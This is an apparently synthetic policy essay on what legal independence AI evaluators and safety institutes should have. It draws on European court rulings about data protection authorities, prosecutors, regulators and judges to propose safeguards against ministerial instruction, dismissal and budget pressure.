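# What legal independence AI evaluators and safety institutes should have

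## Who evaluates advanced AI and what the law means by independence

An AI evaluator is a public or private body that tests AI models or checks a developer's safety practices and reports its findings. The United Kingdom set up one of the first government evaluators in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and other governments, consulting firms and non-profits have followed. Many evaluators are part of a ministry or take fees from the company whose model they test. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, so they have to rely on the evaluator, whose independence is one of the few reasons to trust its results. European courts have ruled on what independence requires of judges, regulators, accident investigators and scientific experts. Their legal tests offer a benchmark for AI evaluators, though most evaluators are not bound by them.

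*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses "AI evaluation" to mean empirical testing of a model or system's capabilities, safety and risks. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) describes the main methods. In automated assessments, software gives a model a large set of tasks and scores its answers. Red-teamers act as attackers and try to get the model to produce harmful output. Researchers also measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it, and observe how a system behaves when it can act with some autonomy.

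An audit is broader than a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An auditor may do both, and examines a company's records, technology and claims to give other people assurance about them. The paper uses "frontier" AI to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence.

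### The evaluators and what hangs on their findings

A safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has changed its name twice since it opened as the US AI Safety Institute. Both are government-embedded, meaning that they belong to a ministry or other executive body and have no legal personality of their own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides the United Kingdom. The British, American and Japanese institutes all began without regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy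 (IAPS). AISI has kept to its non-regulatory role, and said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to impose requirements on developers.

The European Union's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It both tests models and enforces the law. Of the early institutes that the think tank CFG compared in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, only the AI Office had regulatory powers. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. Such a panel mostly weighs evidence that others have gathered.

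Third-party auditors are private and non-profit evaluators that are separate from both the developer and the government. Some are research non-profits, such as METR in California. Others are commercial. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes an evaluation practice that the AI developer Anthropic created with the consulting firm Accenture, and reports that there are already tensions over the publication of findings. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors have become a key part of plans to control frontier AI, but the systems change faster than the methods for testing them.

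The consequences of an evaluator's finding vary widely. Some findings only inform the public. AISI, as Kore and Dhawan note, does not certify any model as safe, so readers must draw their own conclusions from its published results. A finding may also go to ministers as advice, sometimes in confidence, and shape policy without anyone outside government seeing it. Findings may also affect a release. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by AISI and its American counterpart that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before launch. In those cases the developer still made the decision. A test result can lead to a fine only if the evaluator is a regulator or supplies findings to one.

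### Independent of whom

Independence from government means that ministers cannot steer an evaluator's methods or conclusions, either by order or by threatening dismissal or budget cuts. Independence from the tested company means that the developer has no similar leverage through fees, other business or control of access to the model. Impartiality is about the evaluator's own attitude, since a body that answers to nobody may still favour one result.

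The case law on courts contains a similar division. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2021) has separate headings for independence from the executive, from Parliament and from the parties to the case. For an AI evaluator, the tested company is roughly equivalent to a party to the case. A legislature that votes on an institute's funding each year also has power over it.

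An evaluator can be protected from one kind of pressure and exposed to another. The British government pays for AISI, so developers cannot use funding to influence it. But AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on the goodwill of the leading developers. Third-party auditors are less vulnerable to pressure from ministers but more vulnerable to pressure from clients. *Key Institutional Considerations* distinguishes evaluations that companies opt in to from evaluations that they commission and pay for, and finds that the company controls the terms of both. Opting in can come with limits on what the evaluator may report, while payment can create conflicts of interest and very short deadlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes safety claims as resting entirely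 on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. That is a slight overstatement because AISI is neither a developer nor a vendor, although it too can test only the models it is given access to.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has over a hundred signatories, proposes a minimum standard for evaluators who work inside frontier companies. These evaluators keep full editorial control. Their organisations should not be owned or governed by those companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. The standard would allow a flat fee from the tested company. Brundage and colleagues ask for freedom from political as well as commercial influence.

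Neither kind of independence, from ministers or from fees, settles the question of bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some third-party evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement many of whose members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. The complaint is that these evaluators may have made up their minds beforehand. European law handles such complaints with two tests. The subjective test concerns actual prejudice in the person who decides. The test of objective impartiality requires that a body's structure and membership exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, whether or not bias exists.

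Lawyers also distinguish formal from actual independence. Formal independence consists of the legal rules on who appoints the head, who may dismiss them, and who may give orders. Actual independence is how the body behaves, for instance whether it publishes a result that embarrasses its minister. A body can have either without the other. Some of the case law describes a judge's independence as a "state of mind", and Szwed, a legal scholar, notes that something so subjective is hard to assess. Formal guarantees are easier to check, and outsiders can check them before anything goes wrong.

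AISI shows why both formal protection and actual independence are worth tracking. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the institute's mandate shifted twice in fifteen months, from AI safety broadly to national security, and that parliamentary scrutiny has questioned its independence. These findings concern its formal protection, or lack of it. Developers fixed problems after AISI's tests, which is modest evidence of actual independence from companies, since the testers found faults and passed them on. It doesn't show how AISI would behave if a minister disliked a finding.

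Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluator can use its own judgement and report freely, has the technical means to run and repeat its tests, and can keep the work going over time. Lawyers tend to take some of these conditions for granted. Kenya's part in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents illustrates the difference between contributing to an evaluation and having the means to run one. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and Kenyan staff are listed as co-authors of the results. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that co-authorship does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone.

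### The two European courts and their reach

Two courts have produced most of the relevant law. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is the EU's highest court. It interprets EU law, and its judgments bind the EU's institutions and member states. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds the United Kingdom and every EU state.

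The United Kingdom is still bound by the Convention after Brexit, but the Court of Justice lost its general authority over the country when the transition out of the EU ended in December 2020, though it still handles a few matters under the withdrawal agreement. Neither the Court of Justice nor the European Court of Human Rights has authority over the United States. The EU itself has not joined the Convention, so a developer with a complaint about the AI Office would go to the EU's own courts, which apply a matching right to a fair trial under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

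No general rule of European law requires a safety institute, as such, to be independent. The closest rule in the European Convention on Human Rights is Article 6, which gives anyone facing a criminal charge or a dispute over civil rights and obligations the right to a fair hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024) treats "tribunal" as a broad term, with examples that include a forestry disputes committee, a compensation board for victims of crime and the Court of Arbitration for Sport. These bodies all decide disputes, whereas an institute that tests a model and writes a report does not decide anyone's legal rights.

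The Court allows even a body that does decide them to fall short of Article 6 if a court with full jurisdiction, meaning the power to examine every relevant question of fact and law, can review the decision afterwards. So a regulator that fines a developer need not itself be as independent as a judge. But the Court allows lighter review where a decision depends on specialist knowledge, and it considers the safeguards in the original procedure when judging whether that review is enough. Judges would probably be reluctant to second-guess an evaluator's test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. If so, compliance with Article 6 would depend more on the care and fairness of the original evaluation.

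EU legislation requires independence of particular bodies, sector by sector. Data protection authorities, for example, must act with "complete independence", and the AI Act has its own wording for the independence requirements on its expert panel and national authorities. These provisions do not establish a general rule for AI evaluators.

A newer human rights treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, comes closer. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius, and Article 26 ("Effective oversight mechanisms") calls for independent oversight of compliance with the treaty. That is a different job from testing models for dangerous capabilities. Under Article 3, states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and research on systems not yet available for use is mostly outside it. A security institute that tests models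 before release could fall under either exception. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed only one ratification, the EU's, dated 15 May. The United Kingdom and the United States had signed but not ratified the treaty, and the page gave no date of entry into force.

An institute that fails the courts' tests has therefore usually broken no law. The tests are still worth borrowing because courts developed them for people who, like AI evaluators, must judge a matter in which a superior or whoever pays them has an interest. How much of a standard written for judges a research team should have to meet may depend on the task.

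### The four-part formula

The European Court of Human Rights uses a standard four-part test to decide whether a tribunal is independent. It applied the test in *Findlay v. the United Kingdom* (1997), where a soldier's court martial consisted of officers junior to the one who had convened it, and it repeats the test in a factsheet on the independence of the justice system. Each part raises a question about an AI evaluator.

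- Manner of appointment: who chooses the people in charge, and by what procedure? Appointment by a government is not fatal. The Court accepts judges whom the executive or the legislature has appointed, provided they are free from influence and pressure once they sit.
- Term of office: how long do they serve, and can anyone cut the term short? Vague arrangements count against a body. In a Ukrainian case of 2013 the Court objected to the practice of letting judges stay on indefinitely after their terms had run out, pending reappointment.
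- Guarantees against outside pressure: what stops a minister, a funder or a tested company from influencing the work? For an AI evaluator the relevant guarantees would include a ban on instructions, a secure budget and a right to publish.
- Appearance of independence: would a reasonable outsider who knew how the body was set up trust it? The Court treats this as closely linked to objective impartiality and often examines the two together.

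The list is open-ended, and the Court looks at the arrangements as a whole. A strong guarantee in one place may make up for a weakness elsewhere, but some defects are too serious to offset. In *Findlay*, the oath that the officers took did not make up for the court martial's defects.

The formula does not cover access to the facts. That gap hardly matters for courts, because a body without the power to examine the facts and law of a dispute does not count as a tribunal. AISI has no such power over developers, and third-party auditors see only what their contracts allow. For AI evaluators, the four questions therefore need a fifth, taken from Adan and colleagues, on whether the evaluator can access the model, rerun the test, and continue its work when the current agreement ends.

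## Freedom from government instruction

A ban on instructions is the most basic guarantee against outside pressure, because a fixed term and a secure budget do little to protect an evaluator that must obey a minister. The Court of Justice gave the ban its strictest form in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), a 2010 case about data protection authorities, which check whether companies and public offices handle personal data lawfully. A 1995 EU directive required these authorities to act with "complete independence" but did not define the phrase.

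### The German oversight system

In Germany, commissioners who answered only to a parliament and normally took no instructions supervised the data held by public bodies. Separate authorities supervised private companies, and every state's laws placed those authorities under the state government's oversight. The European Commission regarded this oversight as a breach of the directive and sued Germany in November 2007.

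The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, joined the case on the Commission's side. Its *Mémoire en intervention au soutien des conclusions de la requérante* (2008) describes three kinds of oversight. Legal oversight let the state government check whether a decision was lawful. Substantive oversight also let it review the decision's policy content. Administrative oversight covered the running of the authority, down to approving staff leave. Every authority that supervised the private sector was under administrative oversight and either legal or substantive oversight.

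The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2010) records Germany's argument that the authorities needed only "functional" independence, meaning freedom from the companies they supervised and from external influence. Germany argued that a state government was not external to its own administration. It described the government's oversight as an internal check, carried out by officials who had to pursue the directive's aims just as the authorities did, and intended only to ensure that the authorities obeyed the law.

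A government check on legality is hard to limit to legal questions. Data protection law relies on open standards such as proportionality, so two careful officials can reach different lawful answers. The European Data Protection Supervisor argued that legal and substantive oversight would therefore be difficult to tell apart in practice. Model testing leaves at least as much room for judgement. If a minister reviewed only whether an institute had acted "reasonably" in calling a model dangerous, the review would soon turn to how many successful attacks count as dangerous.

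The Court rejected Germany's defence in March 2010. It reasoned that an independent public body, in the ordinary meaning of the words, can act completely freely, without instructions or pressure. The adjective "complete" ruled out any direct or indirect external influence, and nothing in the directive limited the requirement to influence from the supervised companies. The directive granted independence to protect the people and organisations affected by the authorities' decisions, not as a privilege for the authorities or their staff. Those decisions had to be objective and impartial, which required freedom from the state's influence too. The Court also compared the national authorities with the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose founding regulation forbids it to seek or take instructions from anybody, and held that the same rule applied to them.

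State oversight of any kind failed this test because it allowed a government to influence the authorities' decisions or, in some cases, cancel and replace them. The Court was willing to accept that Germany wanted only to secure compliance with the law. But the overseers belonged to the general administration, which the state government controlled, and so might not be able to act objectively. The Court also rejected an argument based on democratic legitimacy, pointing out that a parliament or government may still appoint an authority's management and that the legislature may define its powers and require it to report.

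The European Data Protection Supervisor (2010) took the judgment to mean that an authority must not be part of government at all, a question the Court returned to in *Commission v Austria*. The Court uses similar wording for judges. Fair Trials (2019), a defendants' rights organisation, quotes a 2019 judgment requiring Polish courts to act without orders or instructions from any source. The Court therefore expected data protection officials to be roughly as free from instructions as judges.

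### Indirect influence and the mere risk of it

A government can influence an authority directly, by giving it orders or cancelling its decisions, or indirectly, by changing the conditions in which its officials decide. The European Data Protection Supervisor gave the example of an authority that has to supervise the handling of personal data at a large demonstration. The interior ministry wants detailed information about the demonstrators. If the ministry also controls the authority's staff and equipment, it can weaken the supervision without mentioning any decision.

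The Court went further and held that the mere risk of political influence over decisions was enough to hinder independent work. Its first reason was "prior compliance", in which officials adapt their decisions in advance to what they expect the overseer to accept. Suppose a ministry has twice overturned orders against large employers. An official who knows this drafts a warning instead of an order in the third such case. The ministry has influenced her decision without instructing her or overturning anything, and the file doesn't show it. The Court's second reason was public trust. Because the authorities guard the right to private life, they and their decisions must remain above any suspicion of partiality.

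The risk would matter less if a government had no stake in the outcome. Borrowing from the European Data Protection Supervisor's pleading, the Court explained why a state government may be an interested party even when a private company handles the data:

- It may take part in the processing, for example through a public-private partnership or a public contract.
- It may want access to the company's databases for taxation or law enforcement.
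- It may wish to go easy on companies that matter to the regional economy.

The pleading was more specific than the judgment on the last point, noting that companies may weigh the burden of data protection when they decide where to invest. All of this applies to AI. Governments buy advanced models and compete to attract data centres, and their security services want the models' capabilities. A ministry with these interests has reason to prefer a reassuring test result.

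### Whether anyone must prove interference

Ján Mazák, the Advocate General in the case, had advised otherwise. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives the judges a non-binding opinion before they rule. *The Independence Illusion* (2010), a comment from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, quotes his central passage. Mazák saw "nothing to indicate" that the oversight hindered the authorities, and considered that the Commission had to establish such an effect, not merely assert it.

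This argument has considerable merit. The accuser normally carries the burden of proof. Germany told the Court that its system had worked for almost thirty years and had served as a model for data protection laws well beyond its borders. A ruling based on risk alone would therefore condemn an arrangement that might have harmed no one. SCL adds that independence is always relative. If a judge sleeps through the closing arguments, for example, someone has to step in, and that person will probably come from the state.

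The practical weakness of Mazák's position is that interference is hardest to prove where it works best, because officials who comply in advance receive no order that a court could later read. The people most likely to know about it also need the ministry to approve their leave and postings. Interference with an AI evaluator is even harder to prove, because an outsider without access to the model cannot see that a finding is milder than the data behind it, whereas a citizen can at least complain that a data protection authority ignored her case. Any proof would probably arrive after the model's release.

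The Court's position also has a weakness, because "mere risk" has no obvious lower limit. The Court accepted appointment by a government and a duty to report to parliament, though both create some risk, so it cannot have meant that every possible influence disqualifies a body. It rejected the German system because governments had a standing power over the authorities' work and could use it to influence their decisions.

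Someone who designs an evaluator or judges its design should use the Court's test, because the design has to prevent pressure that nobody will be able to prove later. Someone who claims that a minister distorted a particular report is making a factual accusation and should provide the kind of evidence Mazák asked for. Showing that a minister could have blocked a report identifies a defect in the arrangements but does not establish that the report is wrong.

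### An unused power over prosecutors

In 2019 the Court considered whether German prosecutors could issue European arrest warrants when a justice minister had the power to instruct them (C-508/18 and C-82/19 PPU). As far as anyone knew, no minister had ever used that power in connection with such a warrant. One EU state uses a European arrest warrant to ask another to arrest and hand over a person, and only a "judicial authority" may issue one. Prosecutors in Lübeck and Zwickau had issued warrants for two men in Ireland, one accused of murder and grievous bodily injury and the other of organised or armed robbery. Both men argued that the prosecutors were not a judicial authority because they belonged to a hierarchy headed by a justice minister.

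German law let the justice minister instruct prosecutors. The federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz) told the Court in its *Plädoyer in der Rechtssache C-82/19PPU* (2019) that ministers very rarely used this power in individual cases, and that no instruction about a European arrest warrant had come to light in more than fifteen years. A minister could in principle intervene only where several choices were equally lawful. The ministry's lawyers could think of only one theoretical example, an instruction to issue a warrant for an offence as minor as possessing three ecstasy tablets.

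Germany also pointed to a series of safeguards, but the Court of Justice of the European Union found none of them sufficient (*Arrest van het Hof (Grote kamer)*, 2019, in Dutch).

| Safeguard | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors need not follow a manifestly unlawful instruction. | The minister could still influence how they used their discretion. |
| In Schleswig-Holstein, the minister must give instructions in writing and inform the president of the state parliament. | Federal law still permitted instructions, and its general wording did not rule out oral ones. |
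| In Saxony, the governing parties had agreed not to use the power. | The promise did not seem to cover every case. It was not in a statute, and a political decision could reverse it. |
| The suspect can challenge the warrant in court. | Review comes afterwards, and the instruction remains lawful. |
| Neither minister gave an instruction in these cases. | This was irrelevant, because the risk remained. |

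The Court of Justice of the European Union held that prosecutors are not an issuing judicial authority if the executive might direct or instruct them, directly or indirectly, in a specific case. It must be beyond doubt that the decision is the prosecutor's own. The Court's press release, *German public prosecutor's offices do not provide a sufficient guarantee of independence* (2019), reports that Lithuania's Prosecutor General met this requirement because his legal position guaranteed his independence from the executive.

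Germany's lawyers had warned the judges that disputes over instructions would lead to disputes over the transfer of cases between prosecutors, and then over promotions. The prediction is plausible, since a minister can use transfers or promotions to influence a case. But that is a better reason to protect staff against such methods than to tolerate open instructions.

The ruling's narrow scope is a more important limit on its use as a benchmark. The lawyers' association AEA-EAL (2020) notes that the rule against individual instructions does not apply to the European investigation order, which one state uses to ask another to gather evidence. In the arrest warrant cases, the Court relied partly on the right to liberty, but a test report on an AI model does not deprive anyone of liberty. The case for holding an AI evaluator to the same standard therefore has to rest on the need for trust in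 its findings. For that purpose, the prosecutor ruling is most useful as a list of safeguards that sound reassuring but leave the minister's power in place.

### General rules that decide the outcome

Both rulings raise the question of whether a government may instead steer a body through general rules. A second *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18), decided in September 2021, concerned energy regulators. EU directives on electricity and gas reserved certain tasks for these regulators, including setting or approving network tariffs, or at least the methods for calculating them. German law let the federal government set such methods and the conditions for network access by regulation, and the regulator had to apply them.

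Germany defended these regulations as legislation with a democratic basis. The Court held that they encroached on powers that the directives gave exclusively to the regulator. Regulators had to make their decisions without external instructions and be independent of the legislature as well as the government. The directives allowed the government to issue general policy guidelines, but only where these did not concern the regulator's own powers and duties.

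MLex's *Court of Justice* (2009), a summary from a regulatory news service, describes a precedent in telecommunications, a judgment against a German statute that set restrictive conditions on how the national regulator could treat new markets. In that case, as in the energy case, the rules fixed part of the regulator's decision in advance, even though nobody had told it how to decide about a particular company.

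These rulings depend on directives that assigned specific tasks to a regulator, and no comparable law reserves model testing for a safety institute. But they show that a general rule can also work as an instruction. Even if a regulation named no developer, it could fix the pass mark for every cyber-attack test, and an institute required to apply it would no longer decide which models are dangerous.

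### Questions to ask of an AI evaluator

The first question is whether the government has the power to instruct the institute. That depends on the statute, the agreement between ministry and institute, or the ordinary rules of the civil service. A record free of instructions does not show that the power is absent, and neither does a promise like the one Saxony's governing parties made. If the rules are silent, an institute inside a ministry should be presumed open to instruction, because a minister can normally direct ministry staff unless a rule prevents it.

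The next question is whether the power to instruct extends to single cases, meaning a named model or developer, a particular test or a particular report. In a single case, the government might tell the institute to leave out the cyber-attack tests for one company's new model. As a general priority, it might tell the institute to concentrate on biological and cyber risks for the coming year. The European Data Protection Supervisor wanted to protect priorities from instruction too, since a body with limited resources makes a real decision when it chooses what to examine. Letting ministers set priorities would probably fail the strict standard of complete independence. That standard seems too demanding for an institute that a government has set up partly to answer its own questions.

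A workable compromise would let ministers set priorities, provided they do so publicly and before the institute knows which models will be affected, and leave the methods, thresholds and conclusions to the testers. An announcement that the institute will stop testing coding assistants would normally set a priority, but if ministers make it a week before a well-known coding assistant is due for release, it is an instruction about a specific case, however general the wording.

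A third question is whether the minister must give instructions in writing. This requirement did not make German prosecutors independent in the prosecutor cases, and it would not make an instructed evaluator independent. It is still useful where the law permits instructions, especially if the institute publishes them with the report. Readers can then see which parts of the work are the institute's own, which they could not do if the instructions were oral.

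A small extension of the reasoning in these rulings suggests that no one outside the institute should be able to delay or veto publication, although none of the rulings was decided on that issue. The Court objected to a government's power to cancel an authority's decisions, and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued that EU law did not allow political approval of individual decisions in advance. An institute without regulatory powers issues no decisions that a minister could cancel, and outside government its findings have an effect only when people read them. Vetoing its report is therefore like cancelling a regulator's decision, and editing the report is like replacing the decision. Delay can have the same effect as a veto if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

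Giving the minister an advance copy is different, provided the institute does not have to wait for a reply. Confidential advice to ministers is also different, because nobody outside government relies on it as an independent public finding.

### An invented example: the postponed report

A hypothetical institute sits inside a technology ministry. Its rules guarantee "full scientific freedom" but allow the minister to postpone any report for up to 90 days in the public interest. The minister has never done so. The institute finds that a new model gives unskilled users substantial help with cyber-attacks. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks, and in five weeks it will decide whether to build a large data centre in the country.

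The minister has this power and can use it on individual reports, so the institute fails on the first two questions. The guarantee of scientific freedom does not help, since the testers may be free to reach a conclusion that the public still cannot read. The minister is also an interested party in the sense the Court described, because she has an economic reason to favour one company. If she uses the full 90 days, the report will appear almost ten weeks after the model goes on sale.

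Now suppose the minister does nothing. The head of the institute knows about the data centre and that a blunt report might provoke the institute's first postponement. He moves the main finding from the summary to an appendix and describes the help as "moderate". The report comes out on time. This is prior compliance, and the minister can truthfully say that she never interfered. Under Mazák's approach, a critic would have no evidence of interference, but under the Court's, the critic could have identified the defect from the rules before the testing began.

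The ministry might offer to put postponements in writing, to inform parliament, or to promise restraint while the current government is in office. Germany offered the Court versions of all three in the prosecutor cases. Each would make abuse easier to notice or less likely for a time, but the minister would still have the power to postpone.

Delay can be justified, however, for example when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit before the developer has repaired it. The institute can handle this itself under a published rule that lets it release the main finding at once and withhold technical details for a fixed period. If the government insists on its own security check, it could give the task to an official with no responsibility for investment, limit the check to specific passages, and require written reasons that the institute publishes once the danger has passed.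 The institute would still not be completely independent, because someone in government could intervene in individual cases, but that person would no longer be the official who wants the data centre.

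## Protection from dismissal, reorganisation and budget pressure

A government that cannot give an evaluator orders may still be able to remove its director, merge it with another body or cut its budget. The Court of Justice ruled on removals, mergers and the power to appoint in three cases between 2014 and 2020. In the leading case, Hungary had ended its data protection commissioner's term early as part of a constitutional reform.

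### The Hungarian commissioner

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008 for a six-year term. The law then allowed his term to end early only if he died, resigned, had a conflict of interest, could not work for more than 90 days, or committed a listed failing such as making a false declaration of assets. Except after a death or resignation, parliament had to approve his departure by a two-thirds majority. A provision attached to the new constitution ended his term when the constitution came into force on 1 January 2012, although none of these grounds applied and parliament had not voted to approve his departure. A new authority took over his files that day. The President had appointed its head for nine years, on the Prime Minister's proposal.

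In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary argued that independence concerned only how an authority did its work. Neither the old commissioner nor the new authority took instructions, so Hungary thought it mattered little who was in charge. It added that states could choose the form of their authorities, and that Jóri disagreed with the new model and did not want to lead the new authority.

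The Court accepted that states could choose the form of the authority but ruled against Hungary. It held that freedom from instructions was essential, though not enough to protect an authority from all outside influence. If a state could end a term early in breach of its own safeguards, the office-holder would face that threat throughout the term. The threat could lead even an office-holder who was never removed into the "prior compliance" that the Court had warned of in the German case of 2010.

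A state must therefore let the head of a data protection authority serve the full term unless there are "overriding and objectively verifiable reasons" for ending it early. The Court did not accept reorganisation alone as such a reason. The old and new Hungarian bodies had essentially the same tasks, and Hungary could have adopted transitional measures to let Jóri finish his term.

Hungary also argued, more shrewdly, that a commissioner who hopes for a second term or another public post has a reason to please the government too, yet nobody thought EU law prohibited reappointment. The Court did not answer this point. Hungary was probably right about the incentive, but that is a reason to prefer single terms rather than to let governments cut terms short.

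The ruling protects only a term that already exists. EU law at the time let each state set the length of the term, and the Court held Hungary to the six years it had chosen. The same reasoning would not protect a director whom a minister can dismiss at will. The remedy was also weak, because the Court declared a breach but did not order Jóri's reinstatement. Hungary had pointed out that reinstating him would mean removing his successor early, which would repeat the original wrong.

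### Mergers and the power to appoint

Spain merged its telecommunications regulator with its competition authority and several other regulators in October 2013, to save money and make regulation more consistent. The telecommunications regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea, had begun six-year terms in May 2011. The government ended both terms by decrees dated 11 October, with effect from 7 October. A merger was not among the grounds for removal listed in Spanish law.

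In *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016* (2016), the Spanish text of the judgment in *Ormaetxea Garai* (C-424/15), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law allowed the merger, but that the merger alone did not justify dismissing the two men. For the merger to be lawful, the new body had to be competent, independent, impartial and transparent, and people had to be able to appeal against its decisions. The Court reasoned that the risk of immediate removal for a reason not fixed in advance, even if only one board member faced it, could raise reasonable doubts about the regulator's neutrality.

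This protection is slightly weaker than Jóri's. The Court required Spain to have rules ensuring that an early departure did not harm the two men's independence and impartiality, but did not say that they had to be allowed to complete their terms. Spain had no such rules. Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich (2017), in *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities*, describe an earlier Spanish reform whose approach the Advocate General thought would have complied. It let the presidents of the regulators serve out their terms and delayed the appointment of new board members until enough old terms had expired. The article also reports that members of the other merged boards lost their posts early, but only Lorenzo and Ormaetxea went to court.

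The third case arose in Slovakia, which in 2017 transferred the power to appoint and dismiss the head of its energy regulator from the directly elected President to the government. The President challenged the change. In *Prezident Slovenskej republiky* (C-378/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU electricity law did not prevent a government from holding this power (*Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 11 June 2020*, 2020). However, legislation must define the power strictly, and the government must use it on the basis of objective and verifiable criteria that the law sets out clearly and exhaustively.

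The Court left the Slovak Constitutional Court to assess whether Slovakia's own safeguards were good enough, because that court's questions had not mentioned them. The government had pointed to a six-year term, a salary fixed by law and a list of grounds for removal. The Court also allowed ministries to take part in the regulator's tariff proceedings, provided that their views did not bind the regulator and its decisions did not need their approval. By analogy, a minister could appoint an AI institute's director and send written comments on a draft report without compromising the institute's independence, if the director could safely ignore the comments.

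Judges have stronger protection. They normally stay in office until they retire or their term ends, and the Court of Justice of the European Union accepts exceptions only when they are proportionate and justified by legitimate and compelling reasons. In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found violations after Hungary cut short the term of its Supreme Court's president.

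### What secure tenure consists of

Security of tenure means that an office-holder can be removed before their term ends only on grounds and by a procedure fixed in advance. EU legislation now covers much of this in detail. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive that the Court applied in the German and Hungarian cases. The Electricity Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/944 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2019), governs energy regulators, and a University of Liège table of energy law (2026) still lists its rules on terms and appointments.

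| | GDPR, Articles 52 to 54 | Electricity Directive, Article 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Normally at least four years; national law decides on reappointment | Five to seven years, renewable once |
| Appointment | A transparent procedure; a government may appoint | Published, objective criteria and an impartial procedure |
| Grounds for removal | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job | Misconduct under national law, or no longer meeting the directive's conditions on independence |
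| Budget | Separate and public, though it may be part of the state budget | Separate annual allocation, which the regulator decides how to spend |
| Staff | The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members | Enough staff for the work, independent of market interests |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets a shorter minimum term of three years for telecommunications regulators and requires an open selection procedure. For an AI institute, the length of the director's term matters mainly in relation to elections. If a five-year term begins halfway through a parliament, the director will usually serve some of it under a government that did not choose her.

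The list of grounds for dismissal has to be closed, because an open-ended ground such as "loss of confidence" gives the minister nearly as much power as having no list. The American case *Trump v. Slaughter* raises the same issue of whether a president needs a stated cause to dismiss members of an independent agency. AI testing methods change quickly, so a closed list may protect a director who has done nothing wrong but has fallen badly behind. The law can address this by making up-to-date technical competence a condition of the job and having outside experts assess it. The minister should not make that judgement alone, because he or she could easily call an embarrassing report incompetent.

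The dismissal procedure determines who must agree and what they have to explain. Hungary's old rule required two thirds of parliament to agree. The telecommunications rules that applied to Spain, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai*, required the government to announce a dismissal at once, give the dismissed person a statement of reasons, and publish it if that person asked. An institute's director should have at least these protections. Publishing the reasons takes little effort and makes it harder to use an administrative pretext to remove someone over a test result.

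A court should also be able to review the removal, preferably before it takes effect. Lorenzo and Ormaetxea lost their posts in October 2013, and the Court of Justice ruled in October 2016, when their original terms had about seven months left. The Spanish Supreme Court still had to apply the ruling. The European Data Protection Supervisor has better protection, because under its founding regulation only the Court of Justice could dismiss the office-holder, at the request of another EU institution. An AI institute does not need a supreme court to approve every dismissal, but a judge should be able to suspend one quickly.

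An acting director usually has no fixed term, can lose the role at any time and may want the permanent job, which the minister controls. A government can therefore get a more compliant director by leaving the post vacant, without dismissing anyone. The Spanish telecommunications rules extended protection from dismissal to replacements. An institute's rules should also name the deputy who takes over, limit the acting period to perhaps six months and protect the deputy during it. The outgoing director could instead stay until a successor arrives, but the European Court of Human Rights' objection to Ukrainian judges staying on indefinitely suggests that this also needs a time limit.

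### Short contracts and seconded staff

A director on a renewable one-year contract can have every protection against dismissal and still depend on the minister each year, because the minister can let the contract run out. A court then has no dismissal to review, and the minister usually has no duty to give reasons.

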